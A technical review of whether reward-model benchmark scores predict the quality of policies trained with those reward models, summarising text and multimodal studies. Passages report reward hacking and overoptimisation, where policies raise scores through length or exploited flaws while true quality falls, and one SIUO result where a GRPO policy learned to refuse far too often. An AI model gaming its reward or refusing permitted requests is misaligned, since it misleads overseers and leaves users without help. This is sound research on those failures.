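In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge pairs of text answers, which raised its accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. They then trained one policy with the improved judge and another with the original. The policy trained with the improved judge averaged 57.6 points over eight tests, and the other averaged 58.1. The half-point difference could be chance, but the more accurate judge did not produce a better policy overall. Its policy was better at open-ended chat and worse at competition mathematics.

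Most research on this problem uses text-only models, though the arguments don't depend on the prompt being text.

### Mistakes at the top of the ranking

Pairwise accuracy weights all mistakes equally. Suppose a prompt has four answers, A, B, C and D, ranked from best to worst. They make six pairs.

| Reward model's ranking | Pairs ranked correctly | Best-of-4 picks |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 of 6 | A |
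| B, A, C, D | 5 of 6 | B |
| A, B, D, C | 5 of 6 | A |

The second and third models are both 83% accurate, but only the third picks the best answer.

Mistakes at the top matter in reinforcement learning too, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out how much. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, the ideal trained policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

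π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. A smaller β means stronger optimisation, and the exponential then shifts most of the probability to the answers with the highest scores.

To get exact results, they assume that the true quality of the starting policy's answers and the reward model's scores for them are both spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table below shows the results of their formula for two reward models. One reverses the order of the worst 40% of answers, and the other reverses the best 40%. Both are 84% accurate, because 16% of pairs (0.4²) fall entirely inside the reversed part. Each entry is the chance that the trained policy's answer beats one from the starting policy.

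| Reward model | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 | β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 58% | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| Worst 40% reversed | 57% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Best 40% reversed | 57% | 70% | 65% | 60% |

The two flawed reward models do equally well under light optimisation. Under strong optimisation, the one that is wrong about the worst answers does almost as well as a perfect model, while the other trains a policy that improves at first and then gets worse.

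The paper's experiments fit this explanation. Their rewards are based on rubrics, which are checklists that GPT-4.1 writes for each prompt. The team revised one set of rubrics by comparing two very good answers to each prompt, and another by comparing two merely good ones. The first set was more accurate on pairs of strong answers (45.8% against 42.2%, with ties counted as errors) and less accurate on pairs of weak answers (66.7% against 67.9%). Training with the first set produced the better policy in all four settings, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. GPT-4.1 also judged the policies in these comparisons, so the results measure agreement with GPT-4.1, whose preferences may differ from people's.

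### How far apart the scores are

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for Best-of-N. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

Suppose that a policy gives three answers with equal probability, and that two reward models score them as follows.

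| | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Middle answer | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Best answer | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Variance of the scores | | 0.00007 | 0.20 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer i has its own adjustable number, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities p. If training follows the gradient of the average score, true quality q starts to rise at the rate

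Σᵢ pᵢ² × (qᵢ − average q) × (rᵢ − average r).

This is 0.0011 for Model 1 and 0.05 for Model 2, so the less accurate model improves the policy about 45 times as fast at the start. If training went on forever without a penalty, Model 1 would lead the policy to the best answer and Model 2 to the middle one. Real training runs stop much earlier, often after a few passes through the prompts.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version. Let V be the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. The time that the average reward needs to rise by a given amount is at least

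constant × V^(−1/3).

This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is. V differs by a factor of about 3,000 between the two models in the example, so the minimum time differs by a factor of about 14.

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the policy chooses each token through a softmax (as language models do), and that training follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps. Real training estimates gradients from a few sampled answers. The constant also depends on the policy, the penalty and the maximum length of an answer.

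A second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one trains it quickly. It applies only to the simple kind of policy in the example, where every answer has its own number. The fast reward model in the proof orders nearly every pair of answers wrongly, but it gives one good answer a high score and all the others scores close to zero.

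To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, and shrank some of its scores to build a reward model that was perfectly accurate but had low variance. This model improved the policy more slowly than ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly.

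After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of the two. These figures come from only a few reward models, and the low-variance one, which the team built to make the point, contributes a lot to the negative correlation.

### What normalising the scores changes

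Razin and colleagues made the low-variance model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts. They put all the reward models on a common scale, but they used one scaling factor per model for all prompts, so the prompts with shrunken scores still had almost no influence on training.

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rescales the scores for each prompt separately. The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, and GRPO replaces each score r with

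(r − group average) / group standard deviation.

This would undo the shrinking completely. In the three-answer example, Model 1's scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and Model 2's become −1.41, 0.82 and 0.59. True quality then rises at a rate of 0.136 with Model 1, the perfectly accurate model, and 0.111 with Model 2. With two answers in a group, the rescaled scores are always 1 and −1, so the size of the gap between the original scores doesn't matter.

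However, normalising an unreliable gap between scores doesn't make it reliable. Suppose two answers truly differ by 0.01, but each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The reward model then ranks them correctly only 56% of the time. Without normalisation, this prompt would barely affect the policy, but GRPO gives it as much weight as a prompt with a large, reliable gap.

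*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient estimates. The bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so low variance still hurts training, but by making the gradient estimates noisier. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results with a Bradley-Terry style reward but made little difference when the reward was an exact check of right or wrong.

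However, Ge and Liang (2026) prove in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division speeds up learning under mild conditions, although they found no statistically significant difference between normalisation schemes at 7 billion parameters.

Normalisation therefore weakens Razin and colleagues' result considerably, because it solves the problem of an accurate reward model whose scores are merely squeezed together. Low variance remains a concern when the small gaps between scores are mostly noise, which seems likely for a real reward model that can hardly tell a policy's answers apart. Razin and colleagues repeated one experiment with GRPO, but it compared public reward models and didn't include the one with shrunken scores.

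### Whose answers the benchmark contains

During policy training, a reward model scores the policy's own answers, while most benchmarks use answers from other models. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models, varying how much of the training data came from the policy's own answers. Three of them show that a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy.

| Training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
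|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

A benchmark made from other models' answers would rank these three reward models in exactly the wrong order for training this policy. Reward models that did well only on other models' answers trained it poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, where the policy produces answers that score high without being good.

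The best reward model can also depend on the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several small language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4% to 90.9%. No single reward model produced the largest gain in true reward for every language model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found less reason to test on the policy's own answers. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after swapping the chosen and rejected labels in a different share of the pairs for each. Every model then took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it. They optimised a policy with each copy, and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

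(gain in true reward with the copy) / (gain when optimising the true reward directly).

They did this with both Best-of-N and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and this result for two sources of test answers.

| Test answers | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| The policy's own answers | 0.64 | 0.65 |

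Using the policy's own answers helped slightly with PPO and hurt with Best-of-N. The two papers may disagree because their reward models varied in different ways. Wen and colleagues varied only the number of wrong labels, so none of their models had an advantage on the policy's answers, whereas Razin and colleagues varied that advantage.

Wen and colleagues also sorted the test answers by true reward. The most informative pairs for PPO were a top answer and a middling one, while for Best-of-N they were a middling answer and a poor one. The researchers suggest that PPO optimises harder and so pushes the policy towards the top of the range, where the reward model's mistakes matter more.

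The prompts matter too. As the team replaced more of the benchmark's prompts with paraphrases, accuracy became steadily less useful for predicting PPO results.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The mildest form, called regressional Goodhart, needs only random error. Suppose that a reward model's score is

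r = q + z,

where q is the answer's true quality and z is independent noise. Choosing answers with high scores favours high quality, but it also favours lucky noise. If both are normally distributed around zero, the expected true quality of an answer with score r is d × r, where

d = variance of q / (variance of q + variance of z).

Wen and colleagues calculate numerically how d relates to pairwise accuracy, but there is also an exact formula:

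accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of a high score that reflects real quality (d) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

If this were the only problem, a more accurate reward model would always be better, and optimising harder would never reduce true quality. Wen and colleagues found that, under Best-of-N, optimising harder reduced true reward for some of their reward models but not for others of similar accuracy.

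For the policy to get worse in this way, the reward model's errors must be concentrated among the answers it scores highest. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a policy's answers is bad but has a feature that earns it a very high score. About 0.2% of answer pairs include such an answer, so the flaw can lower pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Best-of-16 samples will include one on 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 samples on 63%. Reinforcement learning can make these answers more likely at every step, until the policy gives them routinely.

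Researchers call it overoptimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with showing this in experiments where a stronger reward model stood in for human judgment.

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores largely by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept lengths much more stable. RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but a higher score did not always lead to a better policy. According to the paper, weaknesses that a policy could exploit mattered more.

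### Benchmark scores and trained policies

The studies by Razin, Wen and their colleagues treat one reward model's scores as the truth when evaluating another. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes instead. The team selected nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. For each reward model, the team paired the top-scoring answer to each prompt with another of the 16, then trained a separate copy of Llama on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no reinforcement learning. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and collected 12,190 votes.

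The best of the nine trained models scored 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best would win about 56% of the votes between them. The original Llama scored 1178. Four of the trained models scored slightly below it, including those trained with the two Skywork-Reward models, which ranked near the top of RewardBench. The margins of error are about 9 points either way, so these four weren't clearly worse than the original, but they showed no clear improvement either.

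Among these top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results after training, while accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena had a correlation of 0.77 with those results. So accuracy can be a useful predictor, depending on which pairs it is measured on. However, the comparison favored the earlier votes because they came from the same website as the final votes.

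With nine models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team chose this measure from many. The small sample also makes the negative RewardBench result uncertain. All nine reward models scored high on RewardBench, so their scores differed little.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the trained policy's performance slightly better than the reward model's average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

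Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 in two ways. One was Best-of-N, in which 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to questions from seven tests. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with their Best-of-N results.

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 points before training. Reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 brought it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 points of a comparable DPO model. Benchmark scores indicated the outcome only below that range, and then only roughly. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still look good, and the results may hide differences in overoptimisation.

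A mismatch between reward model and policy had a much larger effect. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model line than the policy, or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly for this reason. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

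Newer studies also find that benchmark scores can miss serious failures. Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward kept rising.

Lai and colleagues argue that a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy when it reaches correct verdicts for poor reasons. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's written reasoning with a reference explanation. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave a poor reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A model might, for example, correctly prefer the more sympathetic reply but give its bullet points as the reason. Across their reward models, ordinary accuracy correlated with the policies' results at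 only 0.22 to 0.38. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasoning was also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96.

That contrast seems to depend heavily on the one collapsed policy. Among the six other policies for which the paper gives average results, ordinary accuracy correlates with those results at 0.65 to 0.81, and the stricter measure at 0.81 to 0.92. The stricter measure is still better, and predicting a collapse is valuable, but ordinary accuracy is much more informative when the collapsed policy is left out. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, so the stricter measure may partly favor models that reason like Gemini.

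*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) makes the strongest claim, reporting that language models performed best when trained with moderately accurate reward models. The other studies don't support this as a general rule. Razin and colleagues say that high accuracy does not make a reward model bad for training, and that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train good policies and others train poor ones.

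### Accuracy as a screening test

Accuracy can still rule out bad reward models. Malik and colleagues call it a prerequisite for good reinforcement learning, though not a guarantee. For example, of the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score and, for every policy, the highest reward variance. Policies trained with it made the largest gains in its own score but not in true reward. Training with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less change to the policy.

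Benchmark builders can improve the screening test somewhat. When Wen and colleagues used five answers per prompt instead of two, the best measure's correlation with Best-of-N results rose from 0.64 to 0.68, and its correlation with PPO results rose from 0.64 to 0.69. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with Best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

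For Best-of-N, *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking the highest scores against labelled outcomes and using held-out data to set the sampling budget. For reinforcement learning, a developer could use benchmark accuracy to shortlist reward models, then run a short training test with each one on the policy and prompts they intend to use. People or objective tests should judge the resulting policies, because the reward model's own score also rises during overoptimisation. The training also has to run long enough for a collapse to appear. In *Chasing the Tail*, policies trained with the simpler rubrics reached their best results early and then declined rapidly, so a test that stopped at the peak would have missed the decline.

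## Do multimodal benchmark scores predict results in use?

There is less evidence on multimodal reward models than on text reward models, and it is mixed. Two benchmark papers report that judges with higher scores also select better answers, but an October 2026 study found almost no such link among small reward models. Few teams have trained policies with more than one multimodal reward model.

### Six judges on MMMU-Pro

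In *VL-RewardBench*, Li and colleagues checked whether the benchmark's scores predict success at Best-of-N selection. Two policies, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B-ov, each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about images. Six vision-language models then served as judges, comparing the answers in pairs to select one. The strongest judge, GPT-4o, raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the gain from selection was 0.946 for Qwen2-VL and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision.

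With six judges, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.58 to 0.99 and from 0.40 to 0.99. The relationship is therefore probably positive, but it could be much weaker than the reported figures indicate.

A bigger problem is that vision-language models differ so much in general ability. The 16 models in the benchmark's main results score from 28.2% to 67.2%. A strong model is better at most things, including answering MMMU-Pro questions, and a judge that knows the answer only has to find it among the eight candidates. Suppose that benchmark score and selection gain correlate at 0.93, and that each correlates at 0.95 with the judge's own accuracy on MMMU-Pro. Among judges that are equally good at MMMU-Pro, the remaining correlation would be

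(0.93 − 0.95 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.95²) = 0.28.

The 0.95 is invented, but anyone could measure the real figure by having the six judges answer the questions themselves.

MMMU-Pro is also one of the two sources of the benchmark's 318 reasoning pairs, so the two tests may share some questions, though with different answers. A correlation based only on the general and hallucination pairs would be more convincing.

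Hu and colleagues also report that scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with Best-of-N success on other tasks. The judges on that benchmark also vary widely in general ability, which could explain much of the correlation. Both results are good evidence that a developer should prefer a strong judge to a very weak one, but most developers are choosing between models that are much closer in ability.

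### Two heads with nearly the same score

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues trained two reward models that score almost the same on a benchmark. Both are linear heads on the same frozen 2-billion-parameter backbone, trained to prefer real captions to edited copies. The team ranked the caption pairs by how much the edit lowered the score from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on the quarter of pairs with the largest drops and the other on the quarter with the smallest, using 15,000 pairs for each.

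| Test | Trained on edits CLIP misses | Trained on edits CLIP notices |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The five categories leave out the bias and visual question answering pairs. The 6.4-point gap on hallucination is almost three standard errors, so it is probably real. The gap on reasoning is about 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance.

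CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens, and the captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the edit comes after the 77th token, so CLIP misses many edits because they are late in the caption, not because they are subtle. The experiment still shows that two subsets of the same data can produce reward models with different strengths but similar average scores.

This study is weaker evidence that benchmarks fail to predict results in use. On both model sizes tested, the head that was better at hallucination also scored higher on Multimodal RewardBench. With a 4-billion-parameter backbone and 5,000 pairs per head, the gap was 1.6 points on the five categories (63.1% to 61.5%) and 4.4 points on hallucination, so the benchmark ranked the heads correctly but understated the difference. However, both measures are preference benchmarks. The only result in use compares the head trained on noticeable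 edits with a third head, on an 8-billion-parameter backbone. When selecting among a policy's answers, the head trained on noticeable edits did 3.8 points better than the third head at avoiding captions with invented objects, but 2.9 points worse on questions.

### Picking one answer from sixteen

Li and colleagues tested answer selection directly by sampling 16 answers per prompt from Qwen3-VL policies with 2 and 8 billion parameters. The prompts included 500 hard questions that Claude wrote about photographs. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer.

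| Selection method | VL-RewardBench | Answers from the 2B policy | Answers from the 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | – | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Untrained 2B judge (most probable answer) | 56.9% | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| 2B head | 67.9% | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| 8B head | 68.2% | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Perfect choice | – | 94.0% | 88.4% |

The two heads are level on VL-RewardBench, and which one selects better depends on the policy. On Multimodal RewardBench, the 2B head leads on all released pairs, but the 8B head leads when the bias pairs are left out, so whichever head selected better, one version of the benchmark would have predicted it.

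The untrained judge trails the 2B head by 11 points on VL-RewardBench but by only 1.6 points when selecting from the 8B policy's answers, a gap that could be due to chance. It also beats the 8B head by 2 points on the same selection task. A large benchmark lead can therefore make very little difference in selection, although the higher-scoring model usually still does better.

How much a reward model helps also depends on how often the policy's most common answer is wrong, which a preference benchmark doesn't measure. On the hard questions, the 8B policy gives the same answer in 85% of its 16 samples on average. When that answer is wrong, a majority vote can't correct it, so an outside judge helps a lot. On MathVista and MMMU, two standard tests of questions about images, the policies' majority answers were more reliable, and voting beat the head by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

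There is no obvious way to take a vote on captions. The team scored them with CHAIR, which here is the share of captions that mention an object not in the photograph. No head trained on edited captions did clearly better than greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and needs no reward model. On one set of prompts, the 2B policy's greedy captions scored 34.6%, the captions picked by the 8B head scored 37.6%, and perfect selection would have scored 6.6%.

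These heads can recognise a false detail when a caption is compared with an edited copy that is otherwise identical. But one false edit changed the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of the scores within a set of 16 captions. When captions differ in many ways at once, the other differences can easily outweigh the effect of a false detail.

### Retraining on the policy's own errors

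Li and colleagues then replaced the edited captions with the policy's own mistakes. They used automatic checks to mark the sampled answers as right or wrong, then paired a right answer with a wrong one to the same prompt. This gave 3,462 pairs, 70% from MathVista and MMMU questions and the rest from captions. They kept the same head and backbone.

| Measure | Head trained on edited captions | Head trained on the policy's errors |
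|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, all pairs | 67.9% | 61.5% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 76.9% | 68.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, reasoning | 53.3% | 53.9% |

The retrained head is worse at judging hallucination on the benchmark and better at avoiding it in use. Its chosen captions had a CHAIR score 5.1 points below that of the greedy captions, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 7.1. (The abstract describes the head as scoring lower on every reward benchmark, but its reasoning score on Multimodal RewardBench 2 is slightly higher.)

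The 5.1-point improvement is probably slightly overstated, because the training pairs came from the same sets of answers that the head later chose from. For a cleaner test, the team excluded all pairs for one of the two sets of caption prompts from the training data and measured the head on that set. The improvement was 4.1 points, compared with 6.3 when those pairs were included.

CHAIR also provides both the caption labels and the final measure. It checks only for objects on a fixed list, so it would miss a wrong colour or an invented action, and a head can do well by choosing captions that name fewer of the listed objects. The paper acknowledges that the result doesn't establish that the captions are more factually accurate in general, or that they remain as informative. Each selection result comes from a single seed, and the intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training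 runs.

The benchmark score doesn't have to fall. At 4 billion parameters, the team continued training the old head on 2,400 verified pairs instead of training a new one, and its VL-RewardBench score rose from 68.0% to 69.0%. The paper gives no caption-selection result for that head, so it may have gained less in use.

Results were similar for image generation. Qwen-Image made 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked the objects, counts, colours and positions. A randomly chosen image passed 76.5% of the time. Choosing with an 8B head trained on 3,000 detector-labelled pairs raised the pass rate by 5.4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 10.3. CLIP raised it by 3.0 points without any reward training, while a 2B head trained only on captions did 6.5 points worse than random choice. The same detector again supplied both the training labels and the final score.

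Training the policy with the reward models produced no such advantage. The team trained the 2B policy on pairs of its own answers with Direct Preference Optimization. Its CHAIR score fell from 44.6% to 39.0% with pairs picked by the 8B head, to 41.4% with verified pairs, and to 41.2% with random pairs. Choosing winners at random thus gave most of the benefit. The 8B head's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which leaves less room for errors.

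### BaseReward in reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues tested BaseReward by using it to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO for one pass through the data. They compared BaseReward with R1-Reward, with a rule that gives 1 for an exact match to the known answer and 0 otherwise, and with a hybrid of BaseReward and the rule.

| Test | Before training | R1-Reward | Rule | BaseReward | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
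| Hallucination | 43.1 | 44.9 | 46.3 | 45.4 | **47.5** |
| MMBench | 77.7 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 78.0 | **78.6** |
| MME-RealWorld, perception | 45.2 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 46.4 | **48.3** |
| MME-RealWorld, reasoning | 36.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 38.8 | **39.4** |
| MMStar | 54.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 | **56.9** |
| V* | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.8 | **75.9** | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-Wild | 82.3 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 84.0 | **85.0** |
| WildVision | 48.4 | 51.4 | 46.4 | **54.0** | **54.0** |
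| MathVista | 61.8 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 60.9 | **64.3** |
| Average | 58.3 | 59.2 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 61.0 |

In the paper's results, BaseReward scores higher than R1-Reward on seven of the nine measures and leads by 0.8 points on average. R1-Reward is slightly ahead on MMBench (78.1 to 78.0) and MathVista (61.2 to 60.9), although the paper says BaseReward is superior on all the benchmarks. Some of BaseReward's leads are tiny, and the paper reports no repeated runs or margins of error. V* has 191 questions, so a one-point lead there is about two questions. V* is also a source of training prompts, and the paper doesn't explain whether the training and test questions are separate.

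Even if BaseReward's win were reliable, it would be weak evidence about benchmarks in general. BaseReward scores about 10 points higher than R1-Reward on VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench, but 9 points lower on Multimodal RewardBench. The run's result is consistent with the first two, but comparing two reward models isn't enough to determine which benchmark predicts better. The models also produce their rewards differently, since R1-Reward's are sums of pairwise judgments.

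The hybrid gives a reward of 1 to an exact match and σ(r) to any other answer, where r is BaseReward's score. It was best or joint best on eight of the nine measures. The rule helps where there is one right answer. On MathVista, the rule and the hybrid improved the policy, while both reward models left it slightly worse than before training. On the two conversational tests, LLaVA-Wild and WildVision, the rule alone lowered the score by 2 points.

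The hybrid also depends on the absolute level of BaseReward's scores, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose two wrong answers to a prompt have raw scores of 0 and 2. Their rewards are 0.50 and 0.88, clearly below the 1 for a correct answer. If BaseReward scored every answer to that prompt 3 points higher, the ranking, and therefore the benchmark score, would stay the same, but the rewards would rise to 0.95 and 0.99, and the policy would get almost as much for a wrong answer as for a right one.

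### Other reward models and policies

In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou and colleagues trained scalar and generative reward models on the same pairs and used reinforcement learning to train policies of three sizes. The PPO and GRPO policies appear to have been trained with the scalar model. Accuracy below is averaged over seven preference test sets, and policy results over eight measures, several of which use GPT-4.1 as a judge.

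| | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the scalar reward model | 69.8% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| Accuracy of the generative reward model | 63.3% | 73.5% | 69.6% |
| Policy before training | 56.9 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| Policy trained with the scalar model, PPO | 59.2 | 72.0 | 74.7 |
| Policy trained with the scalar model, GRPO | 61.3 | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| Policy trained with the generative model | 56.2 | 71.6 | 74.1 |

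The scalar model is 6 to 8 points more accurate at every size. With PPO, it also trains the better policy at every size, though the lead is only 0.4 points at 4B and 0.6 at 8B. With GRPO, its policy is better at 2B but worse at 4B and 8B. Switching algorithms while keeping the same reward model changes the result by 1.5 to 3.4 points, which is more than switching reward models does under PPO at 4B and 8B.

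GRPO's low averages at 4B and 8B don't show how much it changed the policy's behaviour. One of the tests, SIUO, pairs images with questions that are harmless separately but call for caution together. At 4B, GRPO raised the share of safe answers from 43.7% to 70.7% but lowered the share of useful answers from 92.2% to 24.0%, apparently because the policy had learned to refuse too often. With PPO, 88.0% of answers were still useful, so the reward model's 79.8% accuracy did not predict the drop in useful answers under GRPO.

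Zou and colleagues also report a case where a more accurate critic accompanied a worse policy. Their main method trains a critic and uses its comparisons to reward the policy. At 8B, a variant of this method had a more accurate critic (78.1% against 72.2%), but its policy scored lower (74.7 against 76.4). The variant's policy answers from scratch instead of improving an answer that people preferred, which may explain the difference.

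Robotics offers some evidence in favour of offline tests. *Large Reward Models* (2026) compares different ways of using vision-language models to reward a simulated robot. Rewarding progress during a task worked best, raising performance from 55.6% (± 3.3) to 58.9% (± 2.2), though the margins overlap. The progress reward also did better offline than a reward for completing the task. On attempts by the starting policy, its ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.874 against 0.660. However, a progress reward also gives feedback before the task ends, which may partly explain why it worked better in use. The result may not carry over to chatbots, since *RoboReward* (2026) finds that vision-language models are far worse at rewarding robot tasks than at judging images or text.

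### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how far apart the compared models are. If a group of judges has a correlation r between benchmark score and results, a narrower group with a fraction u of the original spread in scores should have a correlation of

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

provided that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. The judges in *VL-RewardBench* span 39 points on that benchmark, and the four Qwen3-VL heads in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* span 5.5, about a seventh as much. If r is 0.93 in the wide group, it should be only about 0.34 in the narrow one.

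If scores are normally distributed, the chance that the higher-scoring of two models also does better in use is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between benchmark scores and results in use. This chance is 88% when r is 0.93 and 61% when r is 0.34. Benchmark scores can therefore correlate strongly with results in use across very different judges and still often rank similar heads in the wrong order.

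Spread doesn't explain why the untrained judge did so well at selection despite trailing by 11 points on the benchmark, or why training the head on the policy's errors lowered its benchmark score but improved its selection. Li and colleagues attribute the second result to the benchmark's pairs, which mostly contrast other models' answers, whereas the retrained head learned to separate one policy's successes from its failures.

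The type of reward model probably matters as well. A general-purpose judge such as GPT-4o can work out the answer to an MMMU-Pro question, which helps both on the benchmark and in selection. A small linear head can use only the information its training pairs trained it to extract from the backbone, so changing the training data can improve one ability while weakening another.

Malik and colleagues note that a benchmark's correlation with downstream results depends on which tasks researchers choose. MMMU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, while CHAIR penalises one kind of perceptual error, so one benchmark score may not predict both.

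### A test that would decide the matter

A decisive study would need many reward models with similar scores. Detecting a correlation r with an 80% chance takes roughly

(2.8 / artanh(r))² + 3

models, which comes to 29 for a correlation of 0.5 and about 70 for 0.34. Fully trained reward models would make this expensive, but linear heads take little compute. Researchers could train 70 heads on one backbone with different data, keep those whose benchmark scores fall within a few points of each other, and add a smaller group of ordinary scalar and generative models to see whether the result extends beyond heads.

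Every reward model would then choose from the same sets of 16 answers, written by several policies, for captioning tasks, questions with known answers and open-ended requests. People would judge the chosen captions and open-ended answers without knowing which reward model chose them, so that no automatic check serves as both label and test. The study should compare the benchmark with two other predictors, the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs of the policy's own answers and its accuracy at answering the questions itself.

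Testing six of these reward models in reinforcement learning, with three runs each, would take 18 runs per policy and algorithm. Six models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but repeated runs would show whether results differ more between reward models than between runs with the same one. The team should choose models that rank differently on different predictors, such as one that scores high on the benchmark but low on the policy's own answers.

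A lead of a few points on the benchmark would be a sound reason to choose one model over a similar one if the benchmark still predicted results among such models after accounting for the judges' own ability. If only accuracy on the policy's own answers predicted those results, developers would need to collect labels for their own policy before choosing.
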